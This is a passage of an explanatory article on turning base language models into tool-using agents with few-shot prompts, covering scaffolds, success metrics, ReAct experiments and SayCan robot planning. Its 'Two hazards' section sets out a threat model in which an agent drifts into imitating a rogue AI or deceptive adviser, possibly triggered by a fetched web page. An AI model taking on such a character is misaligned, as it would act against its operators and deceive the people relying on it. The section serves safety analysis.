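# Base language models as tool-using agents: what few-shot prompting achieves, how it fails, and what that means for safety

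## Base models, few-shot prompts and tool-use loops

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The chat assistants most people know are post-trained models, which are base models that developers trained further on instructions, human preferences or task rewards. From 2022 onwards, researchers found that they could get a base model to behave like an agent without that further training. They gave it a few written examples of an agent at work, ran the commands it wrote in the same style, and pasted the results back into its text. Agents built this way looked things up on Wikipedia, played text games, chose actions for robots and, by October 2026, fixed a fair number of real software bugs. They also failed a lot, often in ways that a chat assistant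 would not.

### Continuing a document

Language models handle text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, pretraining adjusts the network to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

At each position, the lower the probability the model gave to the actual next token, the larger its penalty. To generate text, a program samples a token from $p$, appends it to the text so far, and repeats.

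This objective does not reward doing what a text asks for. Suppose the prompt is "List three causes of the First World War." If the text comes from an exam paper, the next line is probably question 2, while on a homework forum it might be a complaint about the teacher. It could also be a list of causes, which is why base models do sometimes answer, but the model has to estimate what kind of document it is in, and a single sentence provides little evidence. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3, the company's large base model from 2020, could produce untruthful or toxic text partly because it was trained to predict internet text rather than to do the task a user wants done.

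OpenAI's remedy had three steps. First, people wrote good responses to customers' prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. People then compared outputs, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters still preferred the tuned models, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, when OpenAI added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to make it follow instructions better.

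All this used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The 2% figure is from 2022 and shouldn't be applied to models that have since gone through long reinforcement learning on agent tasks. If OpenAI's suggestion is right, much of what an agent needs may already be in the base model, and the problem is how to elicit it by prompting alone.

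The usual way to get a base model to perform a task is a few-shot prompt, which contains a few worked examples for the model to continue in the same pattern. If the prompt has three questions with their answers and then a fourth question, an answer is by far the most likely next text. The model is still predicting text rather than following instructions, but the prompt is written so that the likely continuation is also the wanted behaviour. Agent prompts use the same method with longer examples.

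### The loop

A language model only produces text, so turning it into an agent requires a second program, called the scaffold, which builds the prompt, runs the actions and decides when to stop. The scaffold can only run commands it can parse, so the examples in the prompt also set the notation the model must use for commands, called the action format.

Call the text at step $t$ the context, $c_t$. At the start, $c_0$ holds the worked examples and the new task. Each turn of the tool-use loop is then

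$$a_t \sim p(a \mid c_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \,\|\, a_t \,\|\, o_t.$$

The model samples an action $a_t$, the environment $E$ (a search engine, a game, a computer's command line) returns an observation $o_t$, and the scaffold appends both to the context. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including any reasoning the model wrote. The network's weights stay fixed during the run, so the model carries information from one step to the next only through the text in its context. This includes the goal, which is a line or two near the top of the growing context.

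In this invented run, the prompt contains two examples of an agent answering questions about spreadsheets, with each command after the word "Action" and each result after the word "Observation". The prompt ends with a new question about how many orders in a sales file date from March. The model continues with a command to count the rows whose month is "March". The scaffold runs it and appends the result, which is zero. With this odd-looking zero in the context, a likely next command prints the first few rows, which show that the file stores months as numbers. The third command therefore counts the rows whose month is 3, and the result is 412. The fourth action is "finish" with the answer 412, and the scaffold then ends the run.

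If the scaffold had let the model keep writing after its first command, the model would most likely have written an observation next, because an observation follows each command in both worked examples. It might have written 388 rows, or any other plausible number, and then given that number as its answer, even though no program had opened the file. This is good next-token prediction, since the text looks just like a log of an agent counting rows. Pretraining penalised errors on commands and results alike, and it did not teach the model to separate the text an agent supplies from the text that has to come from the world.

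A post-trained chat model has learned such a boundary because its training included a marker that ends its turn. For a base model, the scaffold has to provide the boundary with a stop sequence, a string of characters at which it cuts off generation. Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published the code for ReAct, an early and much-copied agent format that alternates written thoughts with actions. In that code, generation for questions about Wikipedia stops when the model begins a new line with "Observation" and the current step number. For a household text game, where every action fits on one line, generation stops at the first line break.

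The same code gives a fair idea of how much a scaffold silently repairs. If the Wikipedia agent's output doesn't split cleanly into a thought and an action, the program keeps the first line as the thought, adds the label for an action, and prompts the model again. If seven steps pass without an answer, it submits an empty one. A stop sequence keeps the model from writing its own observation, but the model can still state in a thought that the file has 388 rows and finish without running anything.

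Most current scaffolds rely on system prompts, chat templates and prescribed tool formats, which suit base models poorly. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* that base models placed directly in these scaffolds often produce malformed or unstable trajectories. They argue for treating a base model as a "continuation model" rather than an unfinished chat model. Their scaffold formats each run as a structured text log and stops generation after one complete action. It also begins each run with a few steps that a post-trained model took on the same task. This goes a little beyond an ordinary few-shot prompt, because those steps are the start of the run that the base model has to complete.

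Researchers disagree about how much of this help to allow. In the same month, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Before They Can Solve* that base models score near zero on full software-repair tasks, even with many attempts, because they cannot operate the tools. Qin and colleagues got scores well above zero. The two groups seem to differ more in their starting conditions than in their models, since Yu and colleagues have in mind a base model that must operate the scaffold without such help. Any success rate for a "base-model agent" measures the model, prompt and scaffold together.

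### Which of the early models were base models

Much of the early evidence comes from models whose names differ by one word, so readers can easily credit a base model with a tuned model's result. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's record of retired models, lists davinci (the largest GPT-3 model) and code-davinci-002 under "Base GPT models", and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under "InstructGPT models". OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the announcement behind those lists, also names ada, babbage, curie and davinci as the base GPT-3 models.

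OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 twice, once among its "Codex models" with a shutdown date in March 2023 and once among the base models with a shutdown date in January 2024. The Codex heading describes what OpenAI sold it for. The model had no instruction tuning, but its pretraining mixed ordinary text with a lot of code, which probably helps with rigid action formats. A performance gap between davinci and code-davinci-002 is therefore not evidence about the effects of post-training.

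*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays OpenAI's description of how it trained the two tuned models, which also differ from each other. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, those two models allow the closest comparison from that period of a model before and after tuning.

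PaLM-540B, the 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in 2022, was a base model as well. Google gave its instruction-tuned version a separate name, Flan-PaLM.

| Model | Kind | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | base | none |
| code-davinci-002 | base | none |
| PaLM-540B | base | none |
| davinci-002 | base | none |
| text-davinci-002 | post-trained | supervised fine-tuning |
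| text-davinci-003 | post-trained | reinforcement learning from human feedback |

The fourth row is easy to misread. OpenAI announced davinci-002 in July 2023 as a replacement for its older base models, and its model page, *davinci-002*, describes the GPT base models as "not trained with instruction following". The summary table in Yao's code, which compares ReAct results for PaLM-540B and GPT-3, labels the GPT-3 model "davinci-002", but the programs call text-davinci-002, a tuned model. The label is an abbreviation that later became the name of a different model, so anyone who takes it literally today will mistake a tuned model's score for a base model's.

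Surveys can mislead in a similar way. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list prompting "frozen" models as the first of three approaches to tool use, before supervised training and reinforcement learning, and judge it flexible but brittle on long tasks. A frozen model's weights don't change during the experiment, but the model may have had any amount of post-training beforehand. For example, Voyager, a Minecraft agent that the survey classifies as prompting, ran on the post-trained GPT-4.

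Researchers can no longer repeat the 2022 experiments on the original OpenAI models. OpenAI scheduled even davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026, so current work on base-model agents depends on models with published weights.

### Counting successes

Sampling is random, so the same model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Three measures deal with this, each in its own way. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run solves a task. In practice researchers average over several runs, as in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. If a task had $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the standard estimate is

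$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $n$ all turn out to be failures. "Solved in all runs", which Qin and colleagues call Intersection@n, is simply the number of tasks that the model solved every time.

Take two invented models, each with four runs on three tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
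|---|---|---|
| Successes on task 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Successes on task 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Successes on task 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 67% | 83% |
| pass@4 | 100% | 100% |
| Solved in all runs | 1 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same pass@1 and pass@4 scores, but only model A could be left to do any of the tasks unsupervised, and that is true of just one task.

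The same pattern appears in real base models. With one of the scaffolds that Qin and colleagues used, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base reached 7.4% pass@1 and 24.2% pass@8 on 500 software repair tasks, and it never solved the same task in all eight runs. If every task had had the same 7.4% chance of success, pass@8 would have been about 46%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of tasks, and even on those the model succeeded only some of the time.

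Pass@k is the relevant measure when the user can retry easily and immediately recognise a success, for instance because a software test passes. It greatly overstates how well the agent performs when a failed attempt does damage or gives the user away.

### Two hazards

Some people who work on AI safety propose stopping the training of certain models after pretraining and using them for research, forecasting and advice. They reason that reinforcement learning on task rewards trains a system to bring about outcomes over many steps, whereas a base model has been trained only to predict. It should therefore be less likely to skew a forecast to influence the outcome. The claim that base models are less agentic is plausible as far as the training objective goes, but two hazards remain.

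One is a person who builds an agent out of the model anyway. The function that runs Yao's household-game agent is nineteen lines of Python, and anyone who has the weights can write a similar one without permission. The model also won't reliably refuse. OpenAI observed in 2022 that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to misuse, and that the answer was to train them to refuse some instructions. A base model has had neither kind of training, so it is harder to direct than a chat assistant but hasn't learned to refuse requests.

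The other hazard is that the model may start imitating a harmful character, even if the operator has no ill will. Pretraining data includes many fraudsters, saboteurs and fictional machines that turn on their makers, and a base model can continue a text about any of them. Writers on the subject call the imitated character a simulacrum to distinguish it from the model. An ordinary completion only produces text, but in a tool-use loop the scaffold runs whatever commands the character writes and cannot detect that the character has changed. A prompt or fetched web page that happens to resemble the opening of a story about a rogue AI could be enough to cause the change. The hazard also applies to a model used only for advice, because it can imitate a deceptive adviser.

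## ReAct: PaLM-540B with written thoughts, Wikipedia and text games

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) is now the standard early example of a base model working as an agent. The researchers showed PaLM-540B a few transcripts of a person solving a task, with the person's reasoning written between the actions, and had the model continue in the same style on a new task. They tested this on Wikipedia questions, a text game set in a household and a mock online shop. Yao has published code for the experiment.

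### Thoughts as actions

ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") treats a thought as one more kind of action. If $A$ is the set of actions that the environment accepts, ReAct enlarges it to

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible text. Actions from $A$ go through the tool-use loop as usual, but a thought changes nothing in the environment. The context simply grows from $c_t$ to $c_t \,\|\, \hat{a}_t$, and the model samples its next action with that extra sentence in its context. So a thought is only useful if it makes a good next action more probable.

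The question-answering transcripts repeat a thought, an action and an observation in that order, each numbered. A run of the household game can take more than fifty actions, so its transcripts have sparse thoughts, and the model determines when to write one. It writes a thought as a command starting with "think:", and the reply is always "OK."

The Wikipedia agent has three actions. "Search" takes the name of a page and returns its first five sentences or, if no such page exists, five similar titles. "Lookup" takes a string and returns the next sentence on the page that contains it, like Ctrl+F in a browser. "Finish" submits an answer and ends the run. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a much weaker search tool than others available in 2022, so that the model would have to find the right page by reasoning.

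One of ReAct's hand-written examples answers a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The writer searches for the orogeny, notes that the opening sentences don't mention an eastern sector, and looks up that phrase, which leads to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a page that lists two different regions. In the next thought, the writer picks the one in the United States, whose page gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet. Two of the searches don't return the answer, and the writer reacts sensibly each time. A base model can imitate these reactions along with the rest of the example.

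Yao and colleagues' prompts included six such examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, a set of claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They used two for the household game and one for the shop. More examples didn't help on the Wikipedia tasks. The researchers picked the tasks for the examples at random from the training data and, by their own account, simply wrote down their thoughts alongside their actions.

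### Wikipedia made one of the two tasks harder

Yao and colleagues tested what the thoughts and the tools each contributed by deleting parts of the ReAct transcripts and prompting PaLM-540B with the rest. An answer on HotpotQA counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

| Contents of the examples | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
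| Thoughts, no tools | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Tools, no thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts and tools (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Writing thoughts raised the tool-using agent's score by about two points on both tasks. On HotpotQA, which asks questions about Wikipedia, the agents with and without thoughts could both search Wikipedia, yet they scored slightly below the same model answering from memory. On FEVER, both agents scored above the model answering from memory, probably because a true claim and a false one can differ in a single detail that the model is unlikely to have memorised. All of these scores were far below those of systems trained specifically for the tasks, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

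The best prompted results came from combining ReAct with reasoning from memory. Yao and colleagues had the model write 21 separate chains of reasoning without tools and took the most common answer, which scored 33.4% on HotpotQA and 60.4% on FEVER. On HotpotQA, falling back on this vote when ReAct hadn't finished within seven steps raised the score to 35.1%. On FEVER, the better rule started with the vote and used ReAct only when the winning answer had fewer than half of the votes, which scored 64.6%. Both rules are fixed thresholds in a program, although the paper describes them as letting the model decide when to switch. The gains show that the two methods made different enough mistakes for each to make up for some of the other's.

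Allowing ReAct more steps would not have helped, because runs that reached a correct answer almost always did so before the step limit. Only 0.84% of correct HotpotQA runs used all seven steps, and only 1.33% of correct FEVER runs used all five.

The method also needed a very large model. Yao and colleagues tried the same four prompts on versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and ReAct did worst of the four on HotpotQA, which they attributed to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples. Fine-tuning the small models on 3,000 successful transcripts made ReAct the best of the four. With prompting alone, ReAct came only third on HotpotQA even at 540 billion parameters, so in 2022 prompting could turn only the largest base models into agents, and not very well on that task.

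### How the Wikipedia runs failed

Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand. They sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from ReAct, and the same numbers from the prompt with thoughts but no tools.

| | ReAct | Thoughts, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that rested on invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% |
| Failures: reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Failures: search returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
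| Failures: invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Failures: right answer, wrong wording | 29% | 28% |

The samples are small, and with 50 failures the 47% could easily have come out anywhere between a third and 60%. But the difference in invented facts is too large for this uncertainty to matter. PaLM-540B mostly failed by making things up when it had no tools, and by taking the wrong next step when it had tools and real text to work from.

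"Reasoning error" covers several kinds of mistake, including one that Yao and colleagues saw often, and only with ReAct: the model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspected their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token instead of sampling. That may well have made the loops worse, but a model that continues patterns would also be expected to repeat itself, since each repeated step makes the next repetition more likely.

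Yao and colleagues found that an uninformative search derailed the model's reasoning and that the model then had trouble recovering. In one FEVER run they print, the model had to check the false claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program. It searched for Soyuz and got a page that begins by explaining the word as a transliteration. It then searched for "American space program" and got a page on space policy. Neither text mentioned the other subject, so the model concluded "I am not sure if this claim is true or not" and finished with "not enough info".

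The fact that Soyuz is a Soviet programme was very probably in PaLM-540B's pretraining data, but the model didn't use it. Instead it wrote a sentence that appears word for word in the prompt, as the final thought in the last of the three FEVER examples, which is about a song's chart position. The same answer follows it there. One run proves little, but the model seems to have copied that ending because its own situation resembled it. If so, the mistake was a good continuation of the document, even though the model researched the claim badly.

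The last row of the table shows that nearly three in ten answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently. If the samples are representative, counting those as correct would lift both methods to just under 50%, and the two-point lead of reasoning without tools would shrink to less than one point. Some reference answers were also out of date. In one case, a hotel had been enlarged since the HotpotQA question was written, and of the four prompts only ReAct produced the current figure.

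### A household and a shop

ReAct's best-known claims come from two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent moves through a household with commands such as "open fridge 1". It has six types of task: put an object somewhere; clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere; examine an object under a lamp; or put away two objects. A house can have more than 50 locations, and the agent has to go to a cabinet to find out what is in it.

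WebShop is a copy of a shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets an instruction, such as to find a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and succeeds if the product it buys meets every requirement.

| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained agent in the comparison | 37 | 29.1 |
| PaLM-540B, actions only | 45 (best of six prompts) | 30.1 |
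| PaLM-540B, ReAct | 71 (best of six), 57 (average) | 40.0 |
| Human experts | not given | 59.6 |

On ALFWorld, ReAct beat the trained agent, BUTLER, by 34 points with two examples in the prompt. BUTLER had learned from 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. On WebShop, Yao and colleagues claim a lead of 10 points over trained agents, though the lead is closer to 11 over the better one, which had learned from 1,012 human runs. Judging by this table, a base model with one or two transcripts in its prompt could outperform agents built for these tasks.

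That is mostly right, but the 34-point lead over BUTLER overstates the method's advantage. Yao and colleagues wrote three transcripts for each task type and made six prompts by choosing two at a time and varying the order. The best prompt scored 71% and the worst 48%. The average, 57%, is 20 points above BUTLER's score, which is itself the best of eight attempts. A footnote mentions that a fine-tuned GPT-2, a far smaller model than PaLM-540B, had done much better than BUTLER after training on 3,553 tasks. Yao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because its developers had trained it on all task types together.

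Without thoughts, the best results by task type were 88, 42, 74, 67, 72 and 41%, yet the best overall result was 45%. This is possible only if different task types did best with different prompts. The simple average of the six results is 64%, against 75% for ReAct calculated the same way. So a good part of the gap between 45% and ReAct's overall 71% comes from how much the action-only agent's performance varied between prompts, and thoughts seem to have made PaLM-540B more consistent as well as better.

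Thoughts clearly helped PaLM-540B here. With the same transcripts in both prompts, ReAct beat the action-only agent in all six comparisons, by 33% to 90% in relative terms. Without thoughts, the model lost track of where it was. In one printed run, it kept trying to do things with a pepper shaker that wasn't in the sink. A thought such as "now I have cleaned the lettuce, next I need to put it on the table" writes the state of the task into the context, close to where the model needs it.

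Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They rewrote the transcripts so that the thoughts only restated the current goal or subgoal, imitating Inner Monologue, a Google robot system. The best prompt's score fell from 71% to 53%, and the average fell from 57% to 48%. The rewritten thoughts left out any reasoning about when a subgoal was complete or where people usually keep lettuce. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the rewritten example for the lettuce task repeats the sentence "First I need to find a lettuce" four times, and that repetition may itself have hurt the base model's performance.

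In another failed run, the model wrote a false thought about the household, and everything after that went wrong. When a person deleted the false sentence and added a hint to a later thought, the model completed the task. Yao and colleagues present this kind of editing as a promising way for people to correct an agent. It works because the context is the model's only memory of the run, so any text presented there as the agent's own thought will steer its actions, whoever wrote it.

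The list of permitted actions, rather than anything about the model, kept these agents from doing damage. The scaffold had no action for editing Wikipedia, and nobody can buy anything on WebShop. Yao and colleagues chose the environments partly for that reason, and they warned that a model connected to the wider web might look up private information or take harmful actions.

### The "GPT-3" that did better

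In a short appendix, the paper reports that "GPT-3" outperformed PaLM-540B, scoring 30.8% against 29.4% on HotpotQA and 78.4% against 70.9% on ALFWorld. This "GPT-3" was text-davinci-002, a tuned model, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the tuning may explain its lead.

The table that Yao later published with the code makes even that doubtful. It adds the two tasks that the appendix leaves out, and the tuned model scored lower than PaLM-540B on both, with 54% against 62.2% on FEVER and 35.8% against 40% on WebShop. Given the number of tasks in each test, only the FEVER gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The two models also differ in more than tuning, because they came from different companies and had different pretraining data. The ALFWorld prompt was also the one that had worked best for PaLM-540B. ReAct's evidence about pure base models therefore comes from PaLM, and the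 GPT-3 results show only that the format also works on a tuned model.

### How close the examples have to be

In every ALFWorld run, both examples in the prompt showed the same type of task that the agent had to do. An agent that had to heat an egg, for instance, saw two transcripts of heating something. Yao and colleagues matched the examples this way because it was the usual set-up for the game, and they never tested the agent without matching examples.

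Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) suspected that the model was retrieving and adapting the examples in the prompt rather than reasoning about the household. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they varied where the thoughts appear, what they contain, and how closely the examples resemble the task. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) tested more models in a peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* These are its ALFWorld success rates for four of the models, in per cent.

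| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44 | 70 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Objects renamed in the examples | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10 | 50 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
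| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, but the other two played only 60 to save money. A score near 50% from 60 games is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

The most important result is in the bottom row, where both examples came from another task type. Every model's success rate collapsed, although the six types share the same household, the same commands and up to 80% of their actions. Some of the swaps were mild. For example, the agent that had to clean an object got two transcripts about cooling one. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Instruct got examples of putting one object somewhere but had to put away two, and its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. With examples of heating food, which involve putting it in a microwave, the success rate on a plain "put" task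 fell from 18% to zero.

Bhambri and colleagues also say that performance drops significantly when only one of the two examples comes from another task type. In their results, this was true of GPT-3.5-Instruct, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did about as well as before. They also tested a prompt with six examples, one per task type, with the matching one last. The three models whose context could hold it scored close to their normal ReAct rates. So one relevant example in the prompt was usually enough, which weakens their complaint that ReAct forces the designer to write examples for each case, at least for a game with six kinds of task.

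The result with renamed objects is harder to interpret. Verma and colleagues made 36 substitutions in the examples, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", and left the game itself unchanged. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell to 1.6%. They take this as a failure to generalise, which it is, but the failure may be shallow. ALFWorld accepts only its own vocabulary, so an agent that copies "cupboard 1" from the example into a command gets an error even if its plan is right.

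They also claim that the thoughts contribute little. Moving all of them to the start of the run improved every OpenAI model's results. Replacing them with an exhortation to take a deep breath made little difference to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models beyond what chance could explain. But Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that content doesn't matter. The thoughts made some models perform worse. In one printed run, the agent has to put a pencil on a shelf. In its thoughts, it rejects the first shelf because it is empty and the second because it already has a mug on it, and eventually decides that no place in the room will accept the pencil. The agent completed the same task when the thoughts were gathered at the start.

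The criticism is weakest on WebShop, where every model scored between 1% and 7% with ReAct, compared with 40% for PaLM-540B. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly drawn instructions no longer resembled the example in the prompt. But the original prompt used a single example, about buying a deodorant, for all 500 test instructions, so those instructions bore little resemblance to it either. Since scores fell this far in stronger models, with or without thoughts, the cause looks more like a mismatch between the models' output and the scaffold.

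Something like that certainly happened in ALFWorld with GPT-4o, which scored zero on every prompt. It explained why its last action had failed, or justified the next one before giving it, and the scaffold couldn't parse the output. Claude 3 Haiku never produced a valid action. Both models behaved like chat assistants, which are trained to explain themselves to users.

### What carries over to base models

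Bhambri and colleagues couldn't retest PaLM because Google had withdrawn it. All the OpenAI and Anthropic models they used were post-trained, and they don't specify which version of Llama 3.1 8B they ran. So their criticism is based on how tuned models from 2023 and 2024 behave with a prompt designed for a base model. Applying either of its two claims to PaLM-540B requires a separate argument.

The claim that written thoughts improve performance doesn't transfer well to post-trained models. PaLM's performance fell when Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from its prompts, and also when they changed the thoughts' content. A post-trained model may need written thoughts less because its further training has already taught it to carry out multi-step tasks. GPT-4's 70% with actions alone fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that thoughts made no difference to PaLM in 2022.

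The claim about close examples probably transfers to base models, and may well hold more strongly for them. A tuned model can fall back on the instruction in the task description when the examples don't fit. A base model has little besides the pattern in its context, and the copied sentence in the Soyuz run suggests how literally it can follow that pattern. But PaLM-540B reached 40% on WebShop when its only example was a deodorant purchase, so it could apply an example to very different products as long as the sequence of steps stayed the same. We don't know how it would handle a different sequence of steps, because Yao and colleagues always supplied the right one.

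If base models do depend on close examples in this way, someone has to supply a transcript for each kind of task before the agent can do it well. A base model in a tool-use loop would then be less likely to show, by accident, a kind of competent behaviour that its prompt doesn't demonstrate. The need for transcripts would be much less of an obstacle to a person who wants a particular harmful task done and knows how to do it once by hand, since PaLM-540B needed only one or two annotated transcripts.

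## Robots and games: PaLM choosing skills and code-davinci-002 writing programs

In ReAct, PaLM-540B wrote its actions as free text, which the scaffold then had to interpret. This is harder with robots, because a sensible sentence can describe something the robot's arm can't do. In 2022, researchers at Google tried two ways of constraining a base model's output. In one, PaLM-540B only ranked the items on a fixed list of skills. In the other, code-davinci-002 wrote short programs that called the robot's functions. Other groups used OpenAI's Codex models to plan in Minecraft and to learn small games by trial and error. All four systems pursued goals over several steps, but the language model was only partly responsible for keeping to the goal.

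### Choosing from a list

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected PaLM-540B to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot already had a set of skills, each with a short text label such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Given a description of a spilled drink, a language model may well suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen doesn't have one. Their system, SayCan, therefore uses the model to score the existing labels rather than to write actions. It multiplies each label's probability as the next step in the text by an estimate of the robot's chance of carrying out that skill from its current state.

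For a list of skills $\Pi$, an instruction $i$ and the robot's situation $s_t$, the choice at step $t$ is

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i, \ell_{\pi_1}, \dots, \ell_{\pi_{t-1}})\; p(c_\pi \mid s_t, \ell_\pi),$$

where $\ell_\pi$ is the label of skill $\pi$ and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. PaLM supplies the probability of the label, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The robot then carries out the winning skill, the program appends its label to the plan, and the ranking starts again. "Done" is also on the list, and the run ends when it wins.

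The method for estimating success depended on the kind of skill. For picking things up, Ahn and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a network that estimates from the camera image whether the attempt will work. For moving around, the estimate depends on distance, but the scale is so large that the estimate is always close to 1 inside a kitchen. The program treats putting an object down as always possible and gives "done" a fixed value of 0.1. It also rules out any skill that the robot has already completed.

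In one test, the robot stood at the far counter, already holding the sponge, and was instructed to put it on the near counter. The example below applies SayCan's rules to invented numbers.

| Skill | Probability under PaLM | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| find a sponge | 0.60 | 0 (already done) | 0 |
| pick up the sponge | 0.20 | 0 (already done) | 0 |
| go to the near counter | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.116 |
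| put down the sponge | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| done | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

PaLM gets no camera image, and most of the plans in its prompt begin by finding something, so from the text alone it would send the robot to look for a sponge the robot is already holding. The robot's estimates correct this. On the 11 test instructions with unusual starting situations, choosing skills by PaLM's probabilities alone gave a correct plan 18% of the time, compared with 64% when those probabilities were multiplied by the robot's estimates.

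Scoring also suits a base model because the scaffold never has to parse anything, and the model can't invent an observation because it never writes one. But PaLM's probabilities depend on the exact wording of the labels. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores, and that objects that appeared too often in the prompt's examples later got inflated scores.

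### How well the kitchen robot kept to its instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. Three people judged whether the chosen steps would achieve what the instruction asked for (planning) and whether the robot achieved it (execution). Each success required at least two of their three votes. The table also shows results with PaLM replaced by FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The figures are percentages, and those for PaLM come from a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills.

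| Instructions | PaLM, planned | PaLM, executed | FLAN, planned | FLAN, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill (15) | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Abstract nouns, e.g. "a fruit" (15) | 67 | 47 | 60 | 53 |
| Abstract verbs, e.g. "restock" (15) | 100 | 93 | 80 | 67 |
| Steps spelled out (15) | 93 | 87 | 100 | 87 |
| Unusual starting situations (11) | 64 | 55 | 64 | 55 |
| Crowd-sourced requests (15) | 87 | 87 | 73 | 67 |
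| Long tasks (15) | 73 | 47 | 47 | 33 |
| All (101) | 84 | 74 | 70 | 61 |

In a real office kitchen, PaLM's planning success rate was almost the same at 81%, but the execution success rate fell to 60%. The robot's skills limited the system more than PaLM's planning did. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, PaLM planned all 21 test runs correctly, but the robot completed a third of them.

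Most failures on long tasks came from stopping too early. The robot would bring one object when the person had asked for two, because "done" ranked first too soon. This happened even though "done" has a fixed value of 0.1, so it must be about ten times as probable under PaLM as any skill the robot can readily carry out. The prompt is a more likely cause than lost access to the goal, since the full instruction was still in the context. Only five of the prompt's printed examples involve two objects, and the rest stop after one or none.

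PaLM could work out many of the steps from pretraining alone, but it learned to end a plan largely from those examples of finished plans. In a text-only simulation with 50 instructions, Ahn and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt. With no examples, PaLM got the steps right for 52% of instructions, but it both got the steps right and ended the plan for only 10%. One example raised these figures to 74% and 64%, and the full prompt of 17 examples raised both to 88%.

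PaLM's prompt didn't include the results of the robot's actions. The program added "pick up the sponge" to the plan whether or not the robot had picked it up. A failure could show up only indirectly, through the success estimates at the next step, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan couldn't easily react when a skill with a high estimate failed. PaLM helped keep the robot on its goal by interpreting the instruction, ordering the steps and largely determining when to stop. The program helped by restricting the options, removing completed and impossible ones, and making stopping harder.

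### PaLM compared with FLAN

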